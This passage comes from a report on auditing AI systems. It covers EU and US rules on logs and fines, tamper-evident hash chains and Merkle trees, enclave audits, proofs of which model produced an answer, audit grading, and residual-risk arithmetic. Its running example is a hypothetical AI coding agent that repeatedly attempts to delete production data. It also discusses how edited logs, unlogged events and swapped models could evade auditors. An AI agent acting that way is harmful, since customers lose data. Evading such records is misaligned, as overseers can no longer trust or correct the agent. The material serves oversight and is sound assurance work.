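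A more serious weakness is that Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs, in which any later alteration would show. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out this omission. An engineer could delete the line recording a destructive command and leave a log that looked complete. The paper's mathematical model of audits divides faults into four classes. When the provider can alter the records, even an auditor appointed by a regulator finds none of the faults in two of these classes, which include rewritten logs. This result follows from the paper's assumption that such faults leave no usable trace in alterable records, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how often it occurs.

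### Who may inspect, and what they can fine

Providers of some high-risk systems, such as biometric ones, need an outside assessor called a notified body to examine their documentation before launch. Other providers assess their own systems, and an authority may never see the documentation unless it asks. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the authority that supervises the market. Article 18 gives no access to customers, independent researchers or the public.

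The AI Office, part of the European Commission, usually supervises an AI system if the same company or group built both the system and the model it is based on. The AI Office can inspect a company remotely or on site. It can also request information informally, and the company need not answer but must not mislead if it does. A company that does not comply with a formal demand for information risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

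The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* gives the amended fines. A provider that fails in its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized firms, and now for slightly larger "small mid-caps", the lower figure applies. A small firm with a turnover of €40 million would therefore face at most €1.2 million for missing documentation and €400,000 for a misleading answer.

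A provider that never wrote its test reports faces a higher maximum penalty than one that misleads an authority about them. An authority that uncovered a false report would probably also find a breach of the underlying duty. But it would first have to detect the falsification, which is harder if logs can be altered.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to the timetable in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office gained the power to enforce them for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models in August 2027. Developers can sign the Code of Practice as a way to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, according to the European Commission's page on the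 Code.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models, not the systems that other firms build with them. It would not cover the coding agent's company if that company used someone else's model. Signatories accept that they will usually have to use state-of-the-art methods. They may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report that describes the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must apply them when it decides whether to proceed. These criteria must be measurable, but they can be capability levels with no estimate of how often harm would occur. The AI Office may therefore be able to check that a model stayed below a threshold without learning how much risk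 remained.

The Code also calls for evaluation by qualified, independent external evaluators. A signatory can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce. A reviewer can examine the search itself, since one that began a week before release would be weak grounds for the exception.

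Signatories to the Code of Practice must keep detailed records of their safety and risk-management work for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risks. The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it still bind a developer that leaves. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine for breaching them at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

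### California and New York

SB-53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two versions. The law has no general requirement to keep the transcripts behind a summary.

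New York went further at first. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep their written safety protocol and every revision of it for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterward, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). It also required them to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, which was the most direct legal duty of auditability in any of the four sets of rules.

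The final RAISE Act probably does not include the replication duty. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the original text with California's wording, which has no replication duty. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists the final obligations as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk-management documents and reporting safety incidents. This evidence is not conclusive, because a summary can omit details and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that several important original provisions remained. A developer should check the enacted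 bill, S8828, before deciding which test records to discard.

New York could still require more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office within the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules for developers. According to the governor's announcement of the agreed amendments, fines will be at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is modest for companies of this size. Unless the office restores the duty to record tests in enough detail to replicate them, outsiders will depend on what developers volunteer. The reports scored against the STREAM standard left out much of the information a replication would need.

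### Standards and the British toolkit

The medical-device standard ISO 14971 is stricter than Article 9 on timing because it requires the manufacturer to write a plan before assessing a device. The plan sets the criteria for acceptable risk, including the method and criteria for judging overall residual risk. The manufacturer also keeps a risk management file that traces each hazard through the analysis, the safeguards, the proof that they work and the judgement on the remaining risk. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, but a reviewer can hold the manufacturer to the level it chose. Article 9 lets companies with risk management duties under other EU laws combine the procedures, so a maker of AI diagnostic software need not keep two separate systems.

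ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI, requires documented risk assessments, decisions on how to treat the risks, and assessments of the system's effects on people and society. A certificate shows that an auditor examined how the organisation manages AI, but it doesn't establish that any particular AI system is safe enough. ISO/IEC 42006 governs the bodies that issue these certificates. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that it requires the bodies to be impartial but doesn't address whether the records they rely on could have been altered.

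ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives engineers guidance on using AI in a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown. It describes how AI can fail in that role and which methods may help, and supplements established functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

In September 2026, the UK government published an AI Risk Management Toolkit for public bodies. Teams use it to assess their own systems, choose how to treat each risk and score the risk that remains. The treatments include adversarial testing by outside experts, logging, and preserving material for legal or forensic review. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the toolkit specifies that testers must be independent of the project team but not how independent, and that records must be preserved but not that they must be tamper-evident. A team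 could therefore lower its residual-risk score by adding a log that its own staff can edit. Reviewers should ask what evidence justified any reduction in the score.

### The burden on small firms

The obvious objection to these requirements is their cost, since a company with 20 staff cannot afford a documentation department. Legislators have partly accepted this objection. The Digital Omnibus acknowledges that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, and that companies just too large to count as small firms face similar difficulties. The US laws avoid much of the problem by reserving their heaviest duties for the largest developers.

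Critics also complain that documentation requirements reward companies for filling in forms. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described audit as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, a company learns to produce whatever auditors can check, whether or not it reduces risk. A provider could meet much of Annex IV by describing its design choices and human oversight fluently, even if its safeguards worked badly.

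The amended AI Act is meant to reduce the cost without lowering the standard. Small firms and small mid-caps will be able to use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The quality system should be proportionate to the provider's size, but the provider must still "respect the degree of rigour" needed for compliance. The Omnibus did not change Articles 12, 18 and 19, so small firms have the same logging duties and retention periods as large ones.

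The risk of form-filling is a stronger argument against vague duties than against record-keeping itself. Inventing 410 test transcripts that agree with a pass mark fixed three weeks earlier and with the server's count of commands is much harder than writing a convincing paragraph about a company's commitment to safety. These records are also among the easiest to keep, because software produces most of them automatically. The simplified form's effect on auditability will therefore depend on what it omits. Shortening the descriptions would save small firms work at little loss to reviewers, but letting firms replace test logs with a summary would remove the evidence reviewers most need and save hardly any work.

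## Protecting records and checking confidential tests

A company can keep its logs for as long as the law requires and still let its own staff edit them. A reviewer may then reason correctly from an edited log and reach a false conclusion. Even if nobody edits the logs, the developer may refuse to hand over its model, and an outside tester may refuse to hand over the test because a developer who has seen the questions could train the model on the answers.

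### Sealing a log with a hash chain

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short code, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two files with the same hash. So anyone who keeps a document's hash can check later whether the document has changed, even if they have never read it.

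Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version that combines two numbers, *a* and *b*:

**toy hash = last three digits of (7 × a + 123 × b)**

Suppose the coding agent's company logs how many destructive commands its permission check missed in each quarter, and the four entries for a year are 2, 9, 1 and 3. In a hash chain, each hash is calculated from the new entry and the previous hash. In this example, the hash is the last three digits of 7*a* + 123*b*, where *a* is the previous hash, starting at 0, and *b* is the new entry. The first hash is 7 × 0 + 123 × 2 = 246. The second calculation is 7 × 246 + 123 × 9 = 2,829, so the second hash is 829.

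An employee then changes the 9 to a 4. This lowers the year's total from 15 to 10, which matches the prediction from the company's test of the permission check.

| Quarter | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 246 | 2 | 246 |
| 2 | 9 | 829 | 4 | 214 |
| 3 | 1 | 926 | 1 | 621 |
| 4 | 3 | 851 | 3 | 716 |

If the employee changed only the entry, a reviewer who recalculates the second hash gets 214 instead of the logged 829 and knows which entry to check. If the employee also replaced the last three hashes, the log would be consistent. The reviewer could then detect the change only by comparing the final hash with a copy of the original final hash, 851, kept where the employee could not reach it.

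The toy function is also easy to cheat. If the employee changed the third entry to 36, the chain would return to 926 and the final hash would again be 851. A real hash function has to make such substitutes practically impossible to find.

### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

To check one entry against the final hash of a chain, a reviewer needs every later entry too. For an agent that does 2,000,000 tasks a year, that would be slow and would expose the business of many customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. For the original log, with *a* set to 0 for the single entries, the toy function gives these results:

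- The four entries become 246, 107, 123 and 369.
- The first pair, 246 and 107, becomes 883. The second pair, 123 and 369, becomes 248.
- Together, 883 and 248 become the root, 685.

To prove that the second entry is 9, the company sends the reviewer that entry and the hashes 246 and 248. The reviewer hashes 9 to get 107, combines it with 246 to get 883, and combines that with 248 to get 685. If the company had sent a 4, the result would have been 170 instead of 685. For a log of 2,000,000 entries, the company would need to send only 21 hashes with the entry.

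The company doesn't send the other three entries, but in this example the reviewer could easily guess that 246 stands for 2. Real hashes of short entries have the same weakness, because an outsider can hash every likely value and compare the results. The company should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

A Merkle tree also lets the company prove that a later version of the log contains every earlier entry unchanged. Certificate transparency, a system of public logs that exposes fraudulent website certificates, relies on such proofs. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend the same design for the records of AI agents, with outside witnesses who keep each new root.

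### Getting a timestamp from outside

The simplest witness is a timestamping service. The company sends it the root but not the log, and the service adds the date and time and signs the result. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the company had obtained a timestamp for the root of 685 at the end of the year, the altered log's root of 170 would not match it.

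Anything the company changes before it requests the timestamp goes unnoticed. An employee therefore has up to a year to rewrite an entry if the company requests timestamps yearly, but at most an hour if it requests them hourly.

A timestamp could also prove that the company had written down the pass mark for its permission check by 18 May, three weeks before the test, but not that this was the only pass mark it had written down. A developer could obtain timestamps for marks of 5%, 10% and 15% on the same day and later produce whichever suited the result. One remedy is to agree beforehand that only the first mark entered for each test in a single numbered log will count.

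### False and missing entries

Hashes can reveal whether a log entry was changed later, but not whether it was correct when it was written. If the permission check let a command through but recorded it as blocked, the hashed log would contain a false entry that nobody had altered. A reviewer would need a second source, such as the database's own record of deletions, to discover the error.

A sealed log can also omit events. The software setting behind Anthropic's classifier gap switched off logging as well as blocking, so sealing the logs would have protected a record with those flags missing. Numbering the entries reveals later deletions but not events that were never logged. An independent count of requests can reveal that entries are missing. The logging program can also write a line every minute, even when nothing happens, so a period without logging leaves a visible gap.

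Some entries cover only part of what they appear to cover. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements by a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the recording stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the tool's limit. Each hash was correct, but it might have covered only the beginning of a page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the record's makers excluded and why.

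### Running a secret test on a secret model

Suppose an outside tester writes disguised destructive commands to test the coding agent's automated reviewer. The company's engineers can prepare for the commands if they see them in advance, but the model may leak if the company gives it to the tester. They can negotiate access by contract, but each side then depends on the other to honour it.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose memory is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use one so that neither side sees the other's material.

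1. A secure chip measures the software in the enclave by hashing the firmware and the program that the enclave loads.
2. The enclave creates an encryption key. The chip signs the measurements and the public half of this key, using a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. The signed statement is an attestation.
3. The company and the tester each check the attestation. The company then encrypts its model, and the tester encrypts the test program and questions, so that only the enclave can read them.
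4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall score.
5. The chip signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and the enclave publishes this second attestation in a public log.

A reviewer first checks that the signature comes from the hardware maker and that the measurements match software anyone can rebuild from published code. The reviewer then compares the model's hash with the one in the safety case, and the test's hash with the one both sides agreed on. After the audit, an enclave that serves customers can block any model with a different hash from loading.

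The published score comes without transcripts, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the grader made mistakes. The test program could encrypt the transcripts for later inspection, but both sides would have to agree on who may read them.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on three standard tests with 500 prompts each. The enclave could not use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. It processed 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's summary says 21.7 times, but according to the paper's price list, that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

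These costs are still small. If each of the 1,500 staged attempts needed for the coding agent took 1,000 tokens, the prototype would process them in about nine days for $87. Memory was a more serious limit. To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers compressed its parameters to 4-bit numbers. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the full model on a GPU. With 500 questions, chance alone would not easily explain that gap, but the compressed model's shorter context may have contributed to it.

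An enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In a test of dangerous abilities, a weaker copy would make the original look safer than it is. With enclaves that include a GPU, models of this size would not need compression, and Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times. But in 2025 such enclaves could not span several GPUs, which the largest models require.

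All of this depends on the hardware maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by making two memory addresses refer to the same location. Repeating an audit on several makers' hardware would make it harder to pass off a false result as genuine, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

### Proving which model gave an answer

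A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it, and it requires no trust in a hardware maker. The provider of an AI model first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer. *Sable* (2026), a recent design for such proofs, takes as the statement to be proved:

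**y = F(W, x, r)**

Here *y* is the answer, *W* the committed parameters, *x* the prompt, and *r* a random number that determines the model's chance choices. Someone other than the provider must choose *r*, or the provider could try many values and send the answer it liked best.

Checking such a calculation can take far less work than doing it. The provider expresses the model's multiplications and additions as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a check at a point chosen at random from billions will almost certainly expose any cheating. The provider mixes random numbers into the proof to hide the model's parameters.

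Proofs of which model is running are useful for safety assurance mainly because they connect a test to the product. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that an auditor could check whether the model now running is the one that outside evaluators tested. Developers also have reason to want these proofs, which would reveal an insider who had tampered with a model in use.

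### The cost of proof in 2026

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model, and infeasible for large models. By November, the computational overhead had fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

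Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve processed about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. The test used Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model, and 94 times under the heaviest load. The provider also needs 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests.

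The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. If each of the coding agent's 2,000,000 yearly tasks were one such request, the proofs would fill about 38 terabytes and take more than a year to check one after another. Real tasks involve many requests, so the company would probably prove only a sample. Someone else should choose that sample after the agent has given its answers.

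A proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the method accepts only true statements. But the team does not guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the running program all describe the same method. Pogorelec notes that someone still has to compare the Lean statements by hand. No such formal proof covers the program that creates the proofs. An error in that program should not make a sound checker accept a false answer, but it could reveal something about the parameters.

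Anthropic tested FlashProve on a published model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out what a proof for a commercial service would have to cover, including hidden instructions, hidden reasoning and GPUs' normal rounding. The proof would also have to conceal the number of layers in the model. The proposed guarantee allows small deviations. It sets public limits on the share of the calculation that falls outside rounding tolerance and the share of tokens that break the rule for choosing them. That would be enough for most uses, but a single token in the coding agent's output could determine whether a command deletes the test database or the live one.

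### Checking a sample of the calculation

Checking only parts of each calculation takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the provider commit to the intermediate results between groups of layers before it learns which groups it must prove. Proving still took 94.8 seconds for 8 tokens on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Doubling the text to 16 tokens raised the time only to 99.0 seconds, because most of the computation comes from the model's parameters.

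Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, combine hashes with enclaves because they consider that zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation. While the provider trains or runs a model, it saves the intermediate results at the borders between blocks of the calculation and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks some blocks, and an enclave recalculates only those. In tests with two language models, fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) took 11% to 36% longer with this method. The method also produced 131 to 304 gigabytes of saved data for every 2,048 training examples.

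The chance of catching a cheating provider depends on how much of the calculation it altered. If the provider altered 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. If the provider altered only one block, the chance is 1%. The method therefore works best against cheating that affects every block, such as swapping in a cheaper model. Jin and colleagues also found that rounding differences in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, are large enough to hide tampering with a model's answers, and that a more precise format solved this.

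In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) describe a method that adds even less to the provider's running time: 0.97% for LLaMA2, an older model from Meta. They present it as a proof that the provider ran the model correctly, not as a zero-knowledge proof.

### Grading an audit of AI agents

Good records don't help much if the auditor has reason to overlook what is in them, or uses an AI model with the same blind spots as the one being audited. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a protocol that gives every audit of an AI agent three grades, each from 0 to 3. The principal grade concerns who controls the auditor, the substrate grade concerns how many technical components the auditor's AI shares with the agent, and the evidence grade concerns who could have falsified the records.

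| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model family and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | Outside organisation that the company pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed logs with roots held by outside witnesses |
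| 3 | Body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, separate source of data | Records made in an enclave or backed by proofs of model outputs |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a company will not disclose which models it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1.

Suppose the coding agent's company has a second internal team audit the agent. The team uses another AI agent from the same model family to search the company's ordinary logs for destructive commands. The grades are 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so the overall grade is 0. If the first model misclassified a destructive command as harmless, the second may do the same. An engineer could also have rewritten the logs.

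The company then hires an outside firm, which uses models from other suppliers and a fixed program that compares each command with the task's permissions. The firm obtains its data separately, and the agent runs in an enclave that signs its records. The grades are now 2, 3 and 3, and the overall grade is 2. The company could reach 3 with the same technology if somebody else appointed and paid the auditor.

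Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how well internal and external audits would find faults that an invoice-checking agent had missed. In their calculation, the internal audit found and reported 5.9% of the faults in two classes and none in the other two, while the external audit found at least 77.3% in every class. These percentages depend on values that the authors chose rather than measured. Under other plausible values, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the 77.3% falls to 45.8%.

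Their model also suggests that hiring an outside firm can uncover fewer faults than changing the technology. An outside firm that used the agent's own model family found only 8.9% of faults in its worst class, compared with 51.6% for an internal team that used different models and attested records. Evidence from outside the paper supports the concern about shared blind spots, since nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges.

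The overall grade hides much of this. Among arrangements with an overall grade of 1, the worst-case result in the model ranges from 0% to 51.6%. Readers therefore need all three grades, and the protocol requires auditors to publish them.

### A genuine record of the wrong test

Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit gives only "well-attested irrelevance". An enclave could prove that the coding agent's permission check blocked 380 of 400 commands from old logs, but not that a new version of the agent would attempt similar commands. Similarly, attestation would remove doubts about a model's score on the behavioural tests that Seth and Sankarapu criticise, but not about whether the model has hidden objectives.

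Someone therefore has to read the test and judge whether it measures the right thing, which is harder when the questions are secret. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and questions before the audit begins. The regulator can then object to a poor test without the developer learning its contents.

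## Calculating the overall residual risk

Even with trustworthy test results, a developer has to calculate how much risk remains. The coding agent attempts to destroy production data 200 times a year and its company tolerates 0.4 losses a year, so the three safeguards together may miss at most 1 attempt in 500. The permission check missed 20 of 400 commands in its test. Suppose that the automated reviewer missed 30 of 300 disguised commands, and that engineers approved 20 of 100 staged requests that they should have refused.

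### Multiplying the miss rates

| Safeguard | Misses in its test | Miss rate | Attempts still unstopped, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | 20 of 400 | 5% | 10 |
| Automated reviewer | 30 of 300 | 10% | 1 |
| Human approval | 20 of 100 | 20% | 0.2 |

The last column is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a command that fools one safeguard is no more likely than any other to fool the next. In that case:

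**200 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.2 losses a year**

A rate of 0.2 losses per year is one loss every five years, or half the target. Even so, the chance of at least one loss in any year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want a safety case to show both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. The figure of 0.2 is only an assessment of safety. It could be too low if the company was lucky in its tests or if the safeguards do not fail independently.

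### Allowing for luck in the tests

To allow for luck, the company can calculate an upper bound on each miss rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate *u* at which a test would produce so few misses only 5% of the time. For *x* misses in *n* trials, *u* is the solution of:

**P(x or fewer misses in n trials, if the true rate is u) = 0.05**

A computer solves this exactly from the binomial distribution. The bounds are 7.2% for the permission check, 13.3% for the automated reviewer and 27.7% for human approval. (The test record for the permission check gave 7.1%, from a simpler approximation.) Multiplying the bounds gives:

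**200 × 0.072 × 0.133 × 0.277 = 0.53 losses a year**

The product, 0.53, is above the target of 0.4. It is a cautious figure, because the true one could exceed it only if the company had been very lucky in several tests at once. But it has no exact confidence level and is not a 95% upper bound on the number of losses, because the chance that all three bounds hold is only guaranteed to be at least 0.95³, or about 86%.

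A better calculation combines the uncertainties first. The relative standard error of each miss rate is √[(1 − p) ÷ x], which gives 22%, 17% and 20%. Errors in separate tests partly cancel, so engineers add their squares and take the square root, which gives a combined error of about 34%. The approximate 95% upper bound is then 0.2 × e^(1.645 × 0.34), or 0.35 losses a year, which meets the target. The uncertainty in the 200 attempts hardly changes this, because the company counted 410 attempts over 25 months.

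The system therefore fails under one method and passes under another, on the same data. The company has to choose and record its method before it sees the results, as it does with a pass mark.

### Failures with a shared cause

Both 0.35 and 0.53 still depend on the failures being independent, which is the weaker assumption. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls multiplying miss rates "simplistic" because nobody can validate that independence.

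Suppose someone mislabels a live database as "test-2". The permission check lets the agent delete test databases. The automated reviewer and the engineer who gets the request both rely on the same label, so neither flags a problem. Each safeguard works as designed, but the customer still loses its data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason.

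If 1% of attempts defeat all three safeguards in this way, and the safeguards fail independently on the rest, the result is:

**200 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 2.2 losses a year**

Two attempts a year with a shared cause are enough to raise expected losses to more than five times the company's target. Improving each safeguard separately barely helps. If the company halved all three miss rates, it would still expect 2.0 losses a year. With the present safeguards, it would meet the target only if shared causes affected fewer than about 1 attempt in 1,000.

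The separate tests cannot show how often this happens. The measured miss rates are compatible with no losses, if no command gets past all three safeguards, and with 10 losses a year, if the reviewer and the engineers miss every command that the permission check misses.

| How the safeguards fail | Losses a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the measured rates | 0.2 | 18% |
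| Independently, at all three upper bounds | 0.53 | 41% |
| 1% of attempts defeat all three | 2.2 | 89% |
| All miss the same commands | 10 | Almost certain |

A quick first check is to send the reviewer the 20 commands that the permission check missed. If the two fail independently, the reviewer should miss about 2 of them, and it would miss 6 or more only about 1% of the time. Two misses would be encouraging but weak evidence, since the upper bound on the reviewer's miss rate for such commands would still be 28%.

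The company can also make shared causes rarer. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, says that layers of defence need partly independent observations, models and authority. Otherwise one corrupted element can defeat every layer. For example, the coding agent's reviewer could query the database to see whether customers are using it, instead of trusting the label. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity makes a system more reliable, but consider the gain very hard to quantify. They think it probably improves safety much more than it improves the confidence anyone can justify.

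They also recommend designing for recovery. A backup works even if nothing detected the dangerous command, so many of the causes that defeat the other safeguards do not affect it. If backups restored the data in 90% of cases, only 0.22 of the 2.2 losses a year would be permanent. This holds only if the agent cannot also delete the backups.

### Testing the safeguards together

Testers can account for shared causes of failure directly by sending staged attempts through the complete system and counting how many get past all three safeguards. They don't have to assume that the safeguards fail independently, because the count includes any command that defeats all three for a single reason.

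If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail to get through is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the company needs enough attempts to make that chance 5%:

**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

For a joint miss rate of 0.2%, this gives 1,497 attempts without a failure. A looser limit requires far fewer attempts. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives 29 trials for a limit of 10% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

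The test should require little work from engineers. If the safeguards perform as they did separately, about 75 of the 1,497 commands will pass the permission check, and 7 or 8 will reach an engineer. The test would also expose large problems early. A shared cause that affects 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the first 299.

But a good system can easily fail this test. If its true joint miss rate is 0.1%, half the company's limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 1,497 attempts without a failure, so one failure would not show that the system is unsafe. *R-BED* calls a claim "unresolved" when the upper bound on the result is above the limit, and "refuted" only when evidence shows that a required condition has been violated.

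To make the test more forgiving, the company could allow one failure and run about 2,370 attempts, but it has to decide this in advance. If it runs 1,497 attempts, sees a failure and then adds more until the results look acceptable, an unsafe system gets an extra chance to pass, and confidence falls below 95%.

### When staged attempts represent real ones

The formula applies to real use only if the trials resemble it. For the coding agent, that involves several conditions:

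- The staged commands include each kind of attempt about as often as it occurs in real work. If 20% of real attempts are disguised and only 5% of the staged ones are, the company will underestimate its risk.
- The commands are independent. Replaying the same 400 old commands four times does not amount to 1,600 trials. With 400 trials and no failures, the upper bound is 0.75%, or 1.5 losses a year.
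- The versions, settings and workload are those of the live system, and the engineers do not know which requests are staged.
- The testers can tell whether a command would really have destroyed data, for example by letting it run against a realistic copy.

Kinds of attempt that nobody has thought of are the hardest to cover. Suppose the company's test list includes every kind found in its 410 logged attempts. A kind that makes up 0.7% of real attempts would still have had at least a 5% chance of never appearing in those logs. If all such attempts got past the safeguards, they would cause about 1.5 losses a year. Staging more commands would not reduce this uncertainty, because testers would draw them from the same list.

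The company could instead run the agent on copies of real tasks and collect the attempts it makes on its own. If the agent made 1 attempt in 10,000 tasks, the company would need to run about 15 million tasks to collect 1,497 attempts. That would be expensive, but it would catch some kinds of attempt that the testers had not imagined.

### Adding up hazards

H1, the destruction of production data, is only one entry in the hazard log. Suppose that H2 to H11 are ten ways the agent could bring down a customer's service. The company sets a limit of 0.1 outages a year for each, and an overall limit of 0.5. It estimates that each will cause 0.08 outages a year.

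Each of the ten hazards meets its own limit, but together they cause 0.8 outages a year, which is above the overall limit of 0.5. A reviewer who checked the log line by line would miss this. To meet the overall limit, the company has to reduce the average from 0.08 to 0.05 outages a year per hazard. The reductions need not be equal, and the company would do best to start with the hazards that are cheapest to reduce.

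Average frequencies add up whether or not the hazards are linked, so the ten hazards average 0.8 outages a year either way. But a shared cause concentrates those outages in fewer years. If the hazards are independent, there is a 55% chance of at least one outage in a year. If one faulty component triggers all ten together, about 92% of years will pass without an outage, and in a bad year ten services will fail at once. A company with only enough engineers to repair one service at a time should worry much more about the linked hazards.

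Several estimates can also be wrong for the same reason. If all ten figures depend on human approval, and tired engineers miss twice as many bad requests as expected from the test, the total rises from 0.8 to 1.6.

Counting events treats a short outage like the loss of a hospital's records. A common correction is to weight each frequency by severity:

**expected harm = sum of (frequency × harm per event)**

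If a data loss costs £1 million and an outage costs £50,000, then 0.2 data losses a year cost £200,000 on average and 0.8 outages a year cost £40,000. The average yearly cost of data losses is five times that of outages, although outages are four times as frequent.

A probability-weighted total can hide the risk of a disaster. A £1 million loss every five years and a £200 million loss every thousand years both have an expected cost of £200,000 a year, on average. A firm that could pay for the first might not survive the second, so the worst outcomes need separate limits.

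Money is also a poor measure of some harms. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how to compare a large volume of small harms, such as distress from talking to a chatbot, with injuries from an AI-controlled chemical plant. They regard this as a value judgement that also depends on who bears each risk. People's tolerance of risk varies with the technology too. Bloomfield and Rushby report one judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are tolerable only at a hundredth of the rate for accidents caused by human drivers. The record should therefore list the frequency of each harm separately from the weight assigned to it, so that readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

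The total should include ordinary failures of the service around the model, such as a faulty update sent to every customer. These failures leave less of the overall risk limit for the AI. The total will be too low if hazards are missing from the log. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents involving modern aircraft have come from mistakes about what the system needed to guard against, and none from software that failed to meet its specification. In the 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the manufacturer had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor.

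### Rates too low to test

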